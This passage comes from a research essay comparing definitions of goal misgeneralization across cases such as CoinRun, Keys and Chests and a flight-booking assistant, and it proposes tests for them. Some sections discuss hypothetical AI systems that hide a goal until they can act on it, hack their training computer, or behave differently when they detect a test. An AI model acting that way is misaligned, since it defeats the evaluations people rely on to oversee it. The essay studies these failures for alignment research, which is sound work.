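But beliefs affect behavior too, so a variable that affects behavior isn't necessarily a goal. Consider a thermostat that turns on the heater whenever its setting $s$ is higher than its temperature reading $r$. Both start at 20 degrees, so the heater is off. We can turn it on by raising $s$ to 25, or by leaving $s$ alone and tampering with the sensor so that $r$ is 15. Either way, $s-r=5$ and the heater does exactly the same thing, so we can't tell from its response which variable is the goal. We can tell by warming the room, because the reading changes and the setting doesn't.

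By this test, the cheese channels are like the reading, since they change when the cheese moves. The equivalent of the setting would be whatever makes the rest of the network steer toward where those channels are active. That may lie in the network's weights, where a probe of its activations wouldn't find it. But a goal doesn't seem to need a location of its own, because any goal has to consist of simpler parts that aren't goals. On this view, tracking the cheese and steering toward it together make up a mechanism for getting cheese, and a probe that finds the cheese's position has found only one part of it.

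*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests also looking for representations that control rational behavior, can override habits, and combine with other representations in ways that systematically affect what the agent does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* adds that a real goal mechanism should store and stabilize information about the goal, and proposes tests by intervention.

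Researchers could test these conditions on Arghal and colleagues' grids by telling the model to reach the goal square in one run and the key in another, with the grid unchanged. The model should represent the locations of both objects in both runs, but a feature that represents the target should change with the instruction. If researchers then transferred that feature from the second run to the first, the model should head for the key, still represent the goal square's location, and find a sensible route around walls that weren't in the original grid. Arghal and colleagues probed only for a single, unchanging goal, so their results can't show whether the model represents the goal square as its target or only represents where the square is.

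## On which cases do the definitions disagree?

Definitions of goal misgeneralization differ in whether they concern behavior, preferences or the inside of a network, but this difference matters only if it changes which systems count. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the published examples sparse and open to interpretation. The table below applies seven definitions to eight cases.

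"Prose" is Langosco and colleagues' informal definition, and "2.1" is their formal Definition 2.1. "Latent skill" is Shah and colleagues' definition, leaving out trivial tasks such as standing still. "Named proxy" is the definition we built from Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1, and "9" is Friedl and colleagues' Definition 9. "Ranking" is the preference-based definition, and "Inner search" is the one that requires a wrong mesa-objective. "Optimal" means "nearly optimal", because otherwise almost no trained network would qualify under the two definitions that use the word.

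| Case | Prose | 2.1 | Latent skill | Named proxy | 9 | Ranking | Inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Agent that hoards keys | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Agent that follows color over shape | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Agent that gets stuck | No | Depends | No | No | Yes | No | No |
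| Agent that seeks the coin and dies | No | Yes | Depends | No | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier fooled by an altered image | – | – | Depends | – | Yes | – | No |
| Heuristics with no inner goal | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden goal, once the system acts on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Depends" means the answer depends on a fact nobody has established or a standard nobody has set. A dash means the definition doesn't apply. Hubinger's definitions have no column because every failure counts as competent pursuit of the wrong objective under them, unless we correct for mistakes.

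### Could the CoinRun agent have looked for coins?

Koch and Langosco conceded in 2021 that one could describe the CoinRun agent as never having learned to pursue coins. The 2022 paper introduces the example by suggesting that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a different place. The case still counts as goal misgeneralization under the prose definition either way, because the agent acts capably and seems to pursue something other than coins.

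Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether CoinRun counts as goal misgeneralization could depend on how quickly the agent can be tuned to find coins on the test levels. They list CoinRun as an example, but neither they nor Langosco and colleagues measured how quickly a trained agent could learn this. Both groups trained new agents with misplaced coins from the start, which shows that agents can learn the skill, but not that the original agent was close to having it.

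The other entries in this row are doubtful for different reasons. Nobody has computed the two mixtures in Definition 2.1 for CoinRun, and nobody has shown that the agent carries out a search. The agent's goal might also be to get coins, with a false "belief" that they are always at the far right, in which case its ranking of outcomes would be correct.

### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues built the maze game Keys and Chests from an idea by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many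 keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, and count this as goal misgeneralization.

But the agent does open chests, so it isn't obvious that its reward is low. Langosco and colleagues report that it earned much less than on the training levels, which doesn't tell us how far it fell short of the best possible score on the test levels. Suppose a level has three chests, and an efficient agent opens them at steps 10, 20 and 30. A hoarder collects every key first and opens them at steps 60, 70 and 80. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, the two returns are

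$$0.999^{9}+0.999^{19}+0.999^{29}\approx 2.94,\qquad 0.999^{59}+0.999^{69}+0.999^{79}\approx 2.80.$$

The hoarder loses about 5 percent, so its return hardly seems low. But the top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent is carrying, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those. If our hoarder does this after opening two chests and never opens the third, its return is 1.88 and it loses 36 percent. Most of the definitions don't specify how large a loss has to be to count. By Marklund and colleagues' baseline, even the distracted agent does some good, because no chests are opened when there is no agent in the maze.

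The agent's goal is also hard to state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a proxy that gives a reward of $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Depending on $\eta$, it can reward almost only chests, almost only keys, or any mix of the two. Even on levels with few keys, such a proxy favors picking them up earlier than is best, so it matches the intended goal only approximately in training. Hadshar defines goal misgeneralization by goals that are "perfectly correlated" with the intended ones in training, which would rule this game out. But Langosco and colleagues included it as an example of goal misgeneralization where the correlation is imperfect.

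### Color or shape

In the maze experiment with the yellow line, Langosco and colleagues placed the line randomly in every training maze so that no position would favor one goal over another. Across 102 runs, the agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line 89 percent of the time. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is an ordinary capability failure.

Langosco and colleagues call the agent's choice of the gem goal misgeneralization only "if it is meant to collect lines". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same experiment without this condition. They say the training object was rewarding because of its shape, so the agent should have followed shape, though the training reward fits color as well as shape. They also describe the objects the other way round, with a yellow diamond in training and then a choice between a red diamond and a yellow line, but the agent prefers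 color in both accounts.

If the designers wanted lines, the agent's behavior is a failure, and it meets the behavioral definitions about as well as CoinRun does. If they wanted yellow things, the agent has generalized correctly. Someone could write a reward function for the test mazes and check whether the reward is low, but to write it they would have to choose which goal the agent should have learned. The ranking definition has a small advantage here, since we can at least record that the agent ranks the yellow gem above the red line before anyone decides whether that is wrong.

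Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoided the problem in their version of the game, where a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies on a dish. The cheese and the dish are separate objects and only the cheese earns a reward, so the cheese is clearly the intended goal even when the two are apart and the mouse runs to the dish. The researchers also made the dish much more prominent in the mouse's observations, to encourage it to learn the wrong goal.

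### Getting stuck and dying

An agent that gets stuck counts as goal misgeneralization under Definition 9, even though this case should be easy to rule out. It counts because one can construct a utility function that rewards staying put. It could also count under Definition 2.1 if the agent walked straight to a place on the list of possible goals.

Getting stuck can be evidence of a wrong goal, provided that the same goal explains competent behavior elsewhere. At the end of an episode, the distracted agent in Keys and Chests presumably moves much like the agent that Shah and colleagues confused by turning its view upside down. Langosco and colleagues treat the Keys and Chests agent as chasing keys because that also explains what it does in the rest of the maze.

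The agent that dies on its way to a misplaced coin meets Definition 2.1 only because the formula doesn't require the two goals to differ. It meets Definition 9 because some utility function rewards dying in exactly that place.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent oddly gets the more worrying diagnosis if it was nearly good enough to survive the detour. If a few more levels of practice would teach it to survive, its death is goal misgeneralization, with getting close to coins as the other goal. If survival would take a long time to learn, the same death is a capability failure.

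### Altered images

Capabilities and goals are hard to separate in an image classifier, for example when it labels a photograph of a panda as another animal after someone changes a few pixels. Langosco and colleagues mention such images as a reason for working with reinforcement learning instead. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward.

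Shah and colleagues do apply the term "goal misgeneralization" to classifiers. One of their examples, from earlier research, is an algorithm for spotting malignant skin lesions that was more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler. Another classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They interpret these systems as having the goals of detecting rulers and snow.

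Misclassifying an altered image could be a failure of the same kind. A classifier may rely on faint pixel patterns that do predict the right label in ordinary photographs, and nothing in its training discourages this. The alteration then supplies a misleading pattern, much as snow behind a husky would. But anyone can understand and check the task "detect snow", while "detect this pattern of pixels" may just be a name for whatever the network responds to. Shah and colleagues require the task to be non-trivial but give no rule for deciding whether this one is.

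### A booking assistant with and without a goal

The definitions' disagreement over inner goals is easiest to see in a program simple enough to read. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the highest-scoring one. Alice's true weights for these features are −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples, she accepts a night flight, and usually a higher price, to avoid a stop. Her choices also fit the weights 1, −5 and 2, which would describe someone who likes expensive flights and flying at night.

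Suppose an assistant with those weights has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 8. Alice would score them −4 and −11, but the assistant scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight. It searches a list for the option that does best on an explicit objective, so in a modest sense it has a wrong mesa-objective.

If a long table of rules replaces the scoring and gives the same answer for every possible list of flights, Alice gets the same bad bookings. But the program no longer has a mesa-objective, so it doesn't meet the inner-search definition. Any purely behavioral definition must classify the two programs the same way. Under Definition 2.1, the classification depends on whether a goal or a simple rule better explains the bookings.

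Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how easily someone could tune the program, as well as on its behavior. In their example, they assume that someone can simply change the three weights. Correcting the second assistant's thousands of rules might take as long as writing them from scratch, in which case it wouldn't count as capable of booking what Alice wants. Shah and colleagues didn't mean to require an inner goal, but how a program works can still affect whether it meets their definition.

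### Behaving well for an unrelated reason

Shah and colleagues also consider a system that behaves well in training only because it knows its designers may otherwise shut it down. Once it acts on its own goal, its behavior counts as goal misgeneralization under nearly every definition. The exception is the named-proxy definition, which applies only if someone guessed the hidden goal beforehand.

The definitions differ more on when the failure begins. If a definition requires low reward, a system has not failed as long as it behaves well, even after deployment. Under the inner-search definition, the system has already failed if its objective is wrong, even while it behaves well.

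The system could also misbehave before training ends, for instance by hacking the computer that trains it. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure under distribution shift, and they note that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power without any shift. The hacking would therefore fall outside their definition if it happened without such a shift.

Shah and colleagues' definition can include failures that happen during training. In their Tree Gridworld, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test, and they treat everything it has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it thinned out the trees, kept chopping, and usually cut down every one before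 it learned to chop less. By the same reasoning, a system is in a new situation when it is first able to hack its training computer.

### An AI trained to make people happy

In 2023 Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, argued that "misgeneralization" is a misnomer that covers two different failures. Suppose training rewards an AI for making people happy, and the AI appears to do this well.

- In the first failure, the AI does pursue happiness, but its concept of happiness is slightly wrong. As long as the AI is weak, the difference doesn't show. A powerful AI can bring about extreme situations in which it does, such as keeping everyone drugged.
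- In the second, the AI never pursued happiness. It has a mixture of goals that happened to balance out in training at about the right behavior, and the balance tips when its circumstances and abilities change.

Soares added that an AI could fail in other ways, including the hidden goal just described, and that one AI could have both problems. Such an AI might spend most of its resources on unrelated aims and a small share on drugged, vaguely human creatures.

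To fix the first failure, designers have to make the AI's concept match theirs even in extreme cases, while fixing the second means getting the AI to care about one particular thing at all. Soares worried that people who treat the two as one problem will dismiss both as a lack of skill, because they think a smarter AI would know what "happy" means. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people doesn't count as making them happy, but an AI can know what people mean without pursuing it.

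Soares thought the word "misgeneralization" was misleading in both cases, especially the second. He argued that primates who invent condoms aren't misgeneralizing a concept of genetic fitness, because they never had that concept. Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison to support their account, saying that evolution selected for fitness but humans ended up caring about proxies such as food and love.

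Two of the game-playing agents are rough counterparts. The maze agent that follows color seems to have a slightly wrong concept of its target, and the agent that hoards keys has a mix of aims that worked only while keys were scarce.

Langosco replied that only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, which by definition requires the system to do badly on its training objective. If designers reward an AI for making people happy and it puts them in heroin cells, it does well on that objective. The designers specified the wrong objective, so this is misspecification. Langosco agreed with much of the rest, including the point about different remedies.

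The reply is right if the reward would be high for people in heroin cells, which depends on where the reward comes from.

| Source of the reward | Reward for drugged people | The first failure is then |
|---|---|---|
| A count of people who report feeling happy | High | Misspecification |
| Judges who examine each case and reject drugging | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| Ratings that people gave only in ordinary situations | Undefined | Undecided |

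Langosco had the first kind of reward in mind. Soares compared the AI's concept with the one its designers hoped to convey, and didn't say how the reward would treat the extreme cases. So they judged the AI by different standards. Much real training uses human ratings, so it is closest to the last row. The reply in that row depends on extending the reward beyond training, which Langosco finds questionable.

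Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective designers want, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes what the system does. A gap between the first two is specification gaming, and a gap between the last two is goal misgeneralization. By these definitions, the self-reports are a case of specification gaming and the careful judges are a case of goal misgeneralization.

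Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because it is unclear whether training rewarded its harmful answers. OpenAI trained this language model from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If training mostly involved innocent questions, the model may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who compared answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy.

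The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes misspecification from misgeneralization by cause. Misspecification occurs when the goal that developers or users give a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and misgeneralization occurs when the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. The report doesn't mention low training reward as a condition. Under these definitions, Soares's first failure could be either, depending on whether the wrong concept came from the reward or from the model's extrapolation.

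A definition that requires low reward on the training objective excludes an AI that drugs people to earn a high reward. If the AI only has to depart from what the designers wanted, both of Soares's failures count, but so does much specification gaming. The report's example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Under the broader definition, these systems would also have a misgeneralized goal, and the term would no longer distinguish a bad reward from a bad goal learned from a good reward. This is a reason to keep the low-reward condition, even though it leaves some cases undecided.

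### Four choices behind the disagreements

Nearly all the splits come from four choices:

1. Whether the training reward or the designers' intention sets the standard in new situations. The color-or-shape maze and Soares's first failure depend on this.
2. How large the loss has to be, which decides Keys and Chests.
3. Whether the system must have been able to pursue the intended goal. This is what makes CoinRun doubtful under Shah and colleagues' definition, and it also affects the agent that dies.
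4. Which other goals are admissible. The options include any utility function at all, only non-trivial tasks, only goals that someone named in advance, and only goals represented inside the system. The stuck agent, the altered image and the policy made of heuristics all depend on this choice.

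## Can any of these definitions be tested?

A tester for goal misgeneralization has to make those four choices before watching the agent. If we pick the goal afterwards, we can always find one that fits, as happened with Hubinger's definitions. The tester has to name a candidate goal alongside the intended one and say how much reward an agent must lose before the loss counts. The tester also needs a separate measure of competence that works whatever goal the agent is pursuing, and has to specify a possible result that would count against the claim that the agent has the candidate goal.

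Brown and Young's maze experiments met this last requirement. The scores they gave objects imply that an agent reaches object A before object B with probability $\sigma(s_A-s_B)$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If an agent picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, it must pick A over C 88 percent of the time for any scores to fit. Nothing in training forced the agents' choices to follow this pattern.

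Choosing which candidate goal to name is harder. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed color over shape, but in Brown and Young's mazes shape usually mattered more. Agents trained on one object and then another also kept some attraction to features of the first. Brown and Young's model predicts such preferences from an agent's training history, so it could supply a candidate before the test begins.

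### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and found that their agent wasn't pursuing it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out how much such changes to the environment can reveal about an agent's reward function. No experiment can remove the superficial ambiguity that Amin and Singh call "representational", such as whether a coin gives a reward of 1 or 10. The serious ambiguity, which they call "experimental", is between reward functions that really differ, and it remains only because we have watched the agent in too few environments.

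In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that square y, which lies on the way, also has a smaller reward. A maze with different walls shows that the agent values y. In another maze, the agent goes to y because x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of how much the agent values each.

If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a few environments are enough:

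1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose within each pair. Every round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which fixes that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

One environment can contain all these choices, so the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an error of $\varepsilon$. For example, a 20-by-20 grid has 400 states. Finding the states with the highest and lowest rewards takes about 9 environments each, and 7 more give every other reward to within 0.01, for a total of about 25.

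Real experimenters usually can't do this, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only move walls. Their algorithm chooses the next maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tried it on 10-by-10 grids where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. On average, the best method that used a single maze still got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. Later work also varies the environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing experts with the same reward function but different dynamics reveals that function up to a constant. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses the environments itself.

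Amin and Singh's guarantee holds only if the agent has one fixed reward function and behaves optimally for it in every environment. If a trained network makes a mistake in an unfamiliar maze, the method treats the mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that testing the network in more mazes won't fix this unless we also assume something about how it plans.

The agent must also know how each environment works. Levine describes a result in the opposite direction, where we know an agent's utility and infer its beliefs from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between treatments A and B, and we vary the probability that the patient has a hidden condition. The agent knows that A cures 90 percent of patients with the condition and 20 percent of the others. It switches from B to A when the probability reaches 0.5, where A has a 55 percent chance of curing the patient.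 If the agent cares only about cures, it must think that B has a 55 percent chance too. But if it also cares about side effects, it might think that B has a 50 percent chance and accept the 5-point difference to avoid A's side effects. To test for a goal, we therefore need some independent evidence about the agent's beliefs.

### Predicting choices after a shift

Bellot and colleagues calculate how much we could predict about an ideal agent's behaviour after training by learning its goal during training. Their agent has a model of the world and makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. In training, its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct. We see its decisions, their results and the utility, but not the model.

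Now suppose a shift sets some feature of the environment to the value $z$ in every case, and the agent knows this. Let the utility $Y$ be 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. If the agent has no other information about the case, their Theorem 1 lets us rule out decision $d^*$ when there is another decision $d$ for which

$$P_d(z,\,Y{=}1)\;>\;P_{d^*}(z,\,Y{=}1)+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The probabilities come from training. The left side is the least the agent could expect from $d$ after the shift, and the right side is the most it could expect from $d^*$, since every case that lacked the value $z$ in training might now turn out well.

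In their example, 40 percent of patients in training have a particular blood pressure reading. Among them, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. A second drug then gives all patients that reading. We can't rule out treatment 0, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, because we don't know what the agent expects for the other 60 percent. At worst, it expects treatment 1 to fail and treatment 0 to work for all of them, which makes treatment 1 worth 0.4 and treatment 0 worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. With the same success rates, we could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the training patients had that reading. If the agent knows that something has changed but not how, we can never rule out any decision.

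The bound is very conservative. If we treat going for a misplaced coin as a single decision, and 2 percent of training levels have one, the left side is at most 0.02 and the right side is at least 0.98, so we can't rule out that the agent will ignore the coin. Yet in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, misplacing the coin in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. The bound covers every world model that fits the data, but real networks presumably generalize in far fewer ways.

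So far, we have assumed that the agent maximizes the utility we observe, but a test for goal misgeneralization has to establish this. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider an agent that has learned a different utility. They assume only that when the observed utility is 1, the learned utility is also 1 with probability at least $\alpha$. In the medical example, the lower bound on the agent's preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 was originally −0.4. With $\alpha=0.9$, it falls to −0.64. With $\alpha=0$, the agent might value anything, so the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and any choice after the shift is compatible with everything we saw in training. Unless we assume some link between the two utilities, we have to test the agent in the new situations themselves.

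### Systems that respond to being tested

Testing in new situations also has a limit, because a system may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that no behavioral test can identify a system's objective under three assumptions:

- The test covers only finitely many courses of interaction.
- The possible systems include some whose behavior depends on signals that come with being tested.
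- Two of the possible objectives lead to the same behavior throughout the test and different behavior elsewhere.

The theorem comes close to restating its third assumption, though that assumption is still reasonable for large models. Dependence on test signals matters in practice because running more tests of the same kind won't help.

One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a gridworld where the agent has to cross lava by a bridge. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the layouts have them in deployment. One policy always avoids the lava. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third also has the goal of saving steps, and takes a dangerous shortcut when there are few guardrails. All three pass the test, although the second will have a capability failure and the third will competently pursue the wrong goal.

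Santos-Grueiro derives a bound that suggests how to improve behavioral tests, and doesn't conclude that they are useless. The less a system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, the less its behavior can differ between testing and use. If the observations carry at most 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) of information about this, the probability of any given action can differ by at most $\sqrt{2\times 0.005}=0.1$.

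### What tuning costs

Shah and colleagues' definition suggests testing a model by tuning it toward the intended goal and measuring how long that takes. Armstrong and colleagues came close to doing this on CoinRun. Their agent, which used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, trained on ordinary levels and then explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, where it received no rewards. From the images, the algorithm produced two candidates for what training had rewarded, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end of the level. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent then trained on the chosen candidate for another 100,000 time steps.

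| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right and jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both guesses | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The extra training was one two-thousandth as long as the standard agent's original 200 million steps. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is some evidence that the standard agent could learn to get misplaced coins with little further training, as Shah and colleagues' first condition requires.

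The 71.70 percent success rate isn't enough to settle the case. Armstrong and colleagues didn't report what a fresh network achieves in 100,000 steps, so we can't compare tuning with learning from scratch. They also didn't report how often a fully trained coin-seeker succeeds on these levels, so we can't tell whether 71.70 percent counts as doing the task "well".

William_S's proposal, in a comment on Mikulik's note, also relied on training time. It inferred the reward function from the agent's behavior, so random thrashing could score highly. Specifying the reward function beforehand avoids this problem, since nobody would choose one that rewards that exact thrashing. But William_S wanted a measure of competence that depends less on human judgment, and choosing the reward function requires some.

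### Effort relative to ability

For language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues made the comparison between performance and ability precise in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{E[R_\pi]-E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}E[R_{\pi_c}]-E[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the model's score, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the score of random choices, and the maximum is over policies with the same relevant capabilities as the model.

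In one task, the model has to choose two blocks from a set and stack them into the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with errors of around 10 percent. A separate task, estimating one block's height, tests how well the model can measure. A builder that makes the same errors as the model and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest is then simulated 10,000 times. Random towers average 15 centimeters. If the simulated builder averaged 17.4 centimeters and the model 16.8, the model's goal-directedness would be its gain over random towers divided by the builder's gain, or 1.8/2.4 = 0.75.

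Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with each of three block counts. No model clearly made full use of its abilities on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its abilities. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems, but the method doesn't depend on which models are tested.

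The method assumes the model can see how the subtasks fit together and tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. It measures only the goal in the prompt, so a low score means the model isn't fully pursuing that goal but doesn't identify another. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. To show goal misgeneralization, researchers would have to name "finish quickly" as a candidate goal and measure how strongly the model pursues it too.

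### A protocol for a CoinRun-like agent

Suppose an agent has trained on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The intended goal is to get the coin, and the candidate goal is to reach the right-hand end. We also need a reference agent trained to find coins anywhere. The tester has to set thresholds before starting, and the ones below are suggestions.

1. Run the agent on 1,000 new levels of the training kind. It should get the coin at least 95 percent as often as the reference agent. The named-proxy definition and Friedl and colleagues' Definition 9 both require nearly optimal behavior in training.

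2. Remove the coin from 1,000 levels and count how often the agent reaches the right-hand end. It should do so in at least 90 percent. Then pay a fresh network for reaching the end, and check that it needs at least 10 million steps to do as well. This measures competence without using coins, as the prose definition needs, and confirms that the task isn't trivial, as Shah and colleagues require.

3. Build 400 levels with a fork. Both branches are equally long and hard and lead equally far to the right, and a random one contains the coin. An agent that doesn't care about coins should choose the coin's branch about 200 times, and 95 percent of the time the count will be between 180 and 220. Count 240 or more as a preference for coins. Repeat this with an unfamiliar object, in case the agent is drawn to objects in general. This step serves the ranking definition. Arghal and colleagues did something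 similar with a language model, giving it two equally short paths to the goal, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs.

4. Put the coin in random places off the usual route, and let the level continue after the agent takes it, so that an accidental coin doesn't hide where the agent was going. Record separately whether it gets the coin, reaches the end, dies or gets stuck. For goal misgeneralization, it should get the coin less than half as often as the reference agent but reach the end in at least 90 percent of levels. In half the runs, hide the coin from the agent to measure how many coins it gets by accident. This is the main test for the named-proxy definition. It also fits a definition by Armstrong and colleagues, on which the agent acts like a maximizer of the candidate reward everywhere, but like a maximizer of the intended reward only in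 training.

5. Use half the levels from step 4 to fit two kinds of model, one based on the two goals and one based on simple reflexes such as moving right and jumping at obstacles. Then predict the agent's moves in the other half. If a reflex predicts them as well as a goal does, this counts against attributing a goal. The step is a practical substitute for the comparison in Definition 2.1, which Langosco and colleagues computed only for a gridworld.

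6. Tune a copy of the agent on levels with random coins, and train a fresh network on the same levels. Call the skill latent if the copy reaches 90 percent of the reference agent's score in less than 1 percent of the steps the fresh network needs. Measure both on levels with different scenery, so that a landmark can't stand in for the coin. This serves Shah and colleagues' definition.

| Result | Verdict |
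|---|---|
| Competent in 1 and 2, ignores the coin in 3 and 4, learns quickly in 6 | Goal misgeneralization under the prose, latent-skill, named-proxy and ranking definitions |
| The same, but learns slowly in 6 | Goal misgeneralization under all of these except latent skill |
| Prefers the coin's branch in 3, but often dies on the way to the coin in 4 | Capability failure |
| Rarely reaches the end in 2 | Capability failure |
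| A reflex predicts its moves as well as a goal in 5 | Not goal misgeneralization under Definition 2.1 |

An agent that can't recognize coins will ignore them at the fork, and so will one that recognizes them but is indifferent to them. Hiding the coin doesn't distinguish the two either, since neither responds to it. The tester would have to look for a representation of the coin in the network's activations, as the probing studies did for other objects. None of the six steps tests the inner-search definition, which also requires examining the network's internals.

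### From small games to large models

The protocol relies on levels that are easy to generate and a reward that a program can compute anywhere. Neither is generally available for a large language model. Goals are also harder to separate from beliefs in these models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess an animal's drives fairly safely, since feeding and fleeing explain much of its behavior, but we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. If a model contradicts itself and takes no actions, it isn't obvious which statement to treat as its belief. Agents that write code or use tools are easier to study because their actions may conflict with what they say.

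Scoring can also fail. The code checker described by Friedl and colleagues went wrong only on bugs that the engineer would also miss, so the engineer couldn't have scored those answers. Testers can partly avoid this by creating cases whose answers they already know, for example by hiding a subtle bug in a program and asking about it. They then have to assume that the system treats real cases the same way as planted ones.

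| Definition | In a small game | In a large model | What the tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, named proxy | Testable | Testable for goals that someone has named, where outcomes can be scored | The list of goals includes the right one, and the system acts as it would outside the test |
| 2.1 | Testable with a short list of goals and reflexes | Not yet practical | The lists and their prior weights are fair |
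| Latent skill | Testable | Testable by prompting or tuning | A cutoff for "quickly", and that tuning doesn't teach the skill |
| 9 | Testable if "optimal" becomes "nearly optimal" and the tester limits the possible goals | Not testable, since nobody can compute the optimal policies | Which outcomes a goal may depend on |
| Ranking | Testable with matched choices | Partly testable, with choices the model has to act on | Which planning errors are possible, and that the ranking is stable |
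| Inner search | Testable in a few networks that researchers have taken apart | Not testable | That we would recognize an objective if we found one |

Shah and colleagues' latent-skill condition is the easiest to test in large models, because testers can tune or prompt a model without mapping its environment or working out how it plans. But meeting the condition only shows that the model could have done what its designers wanted. To show that it was pursuing something else, testers still have to name that goal, and large models have far more candidate goals than the two in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the wall.
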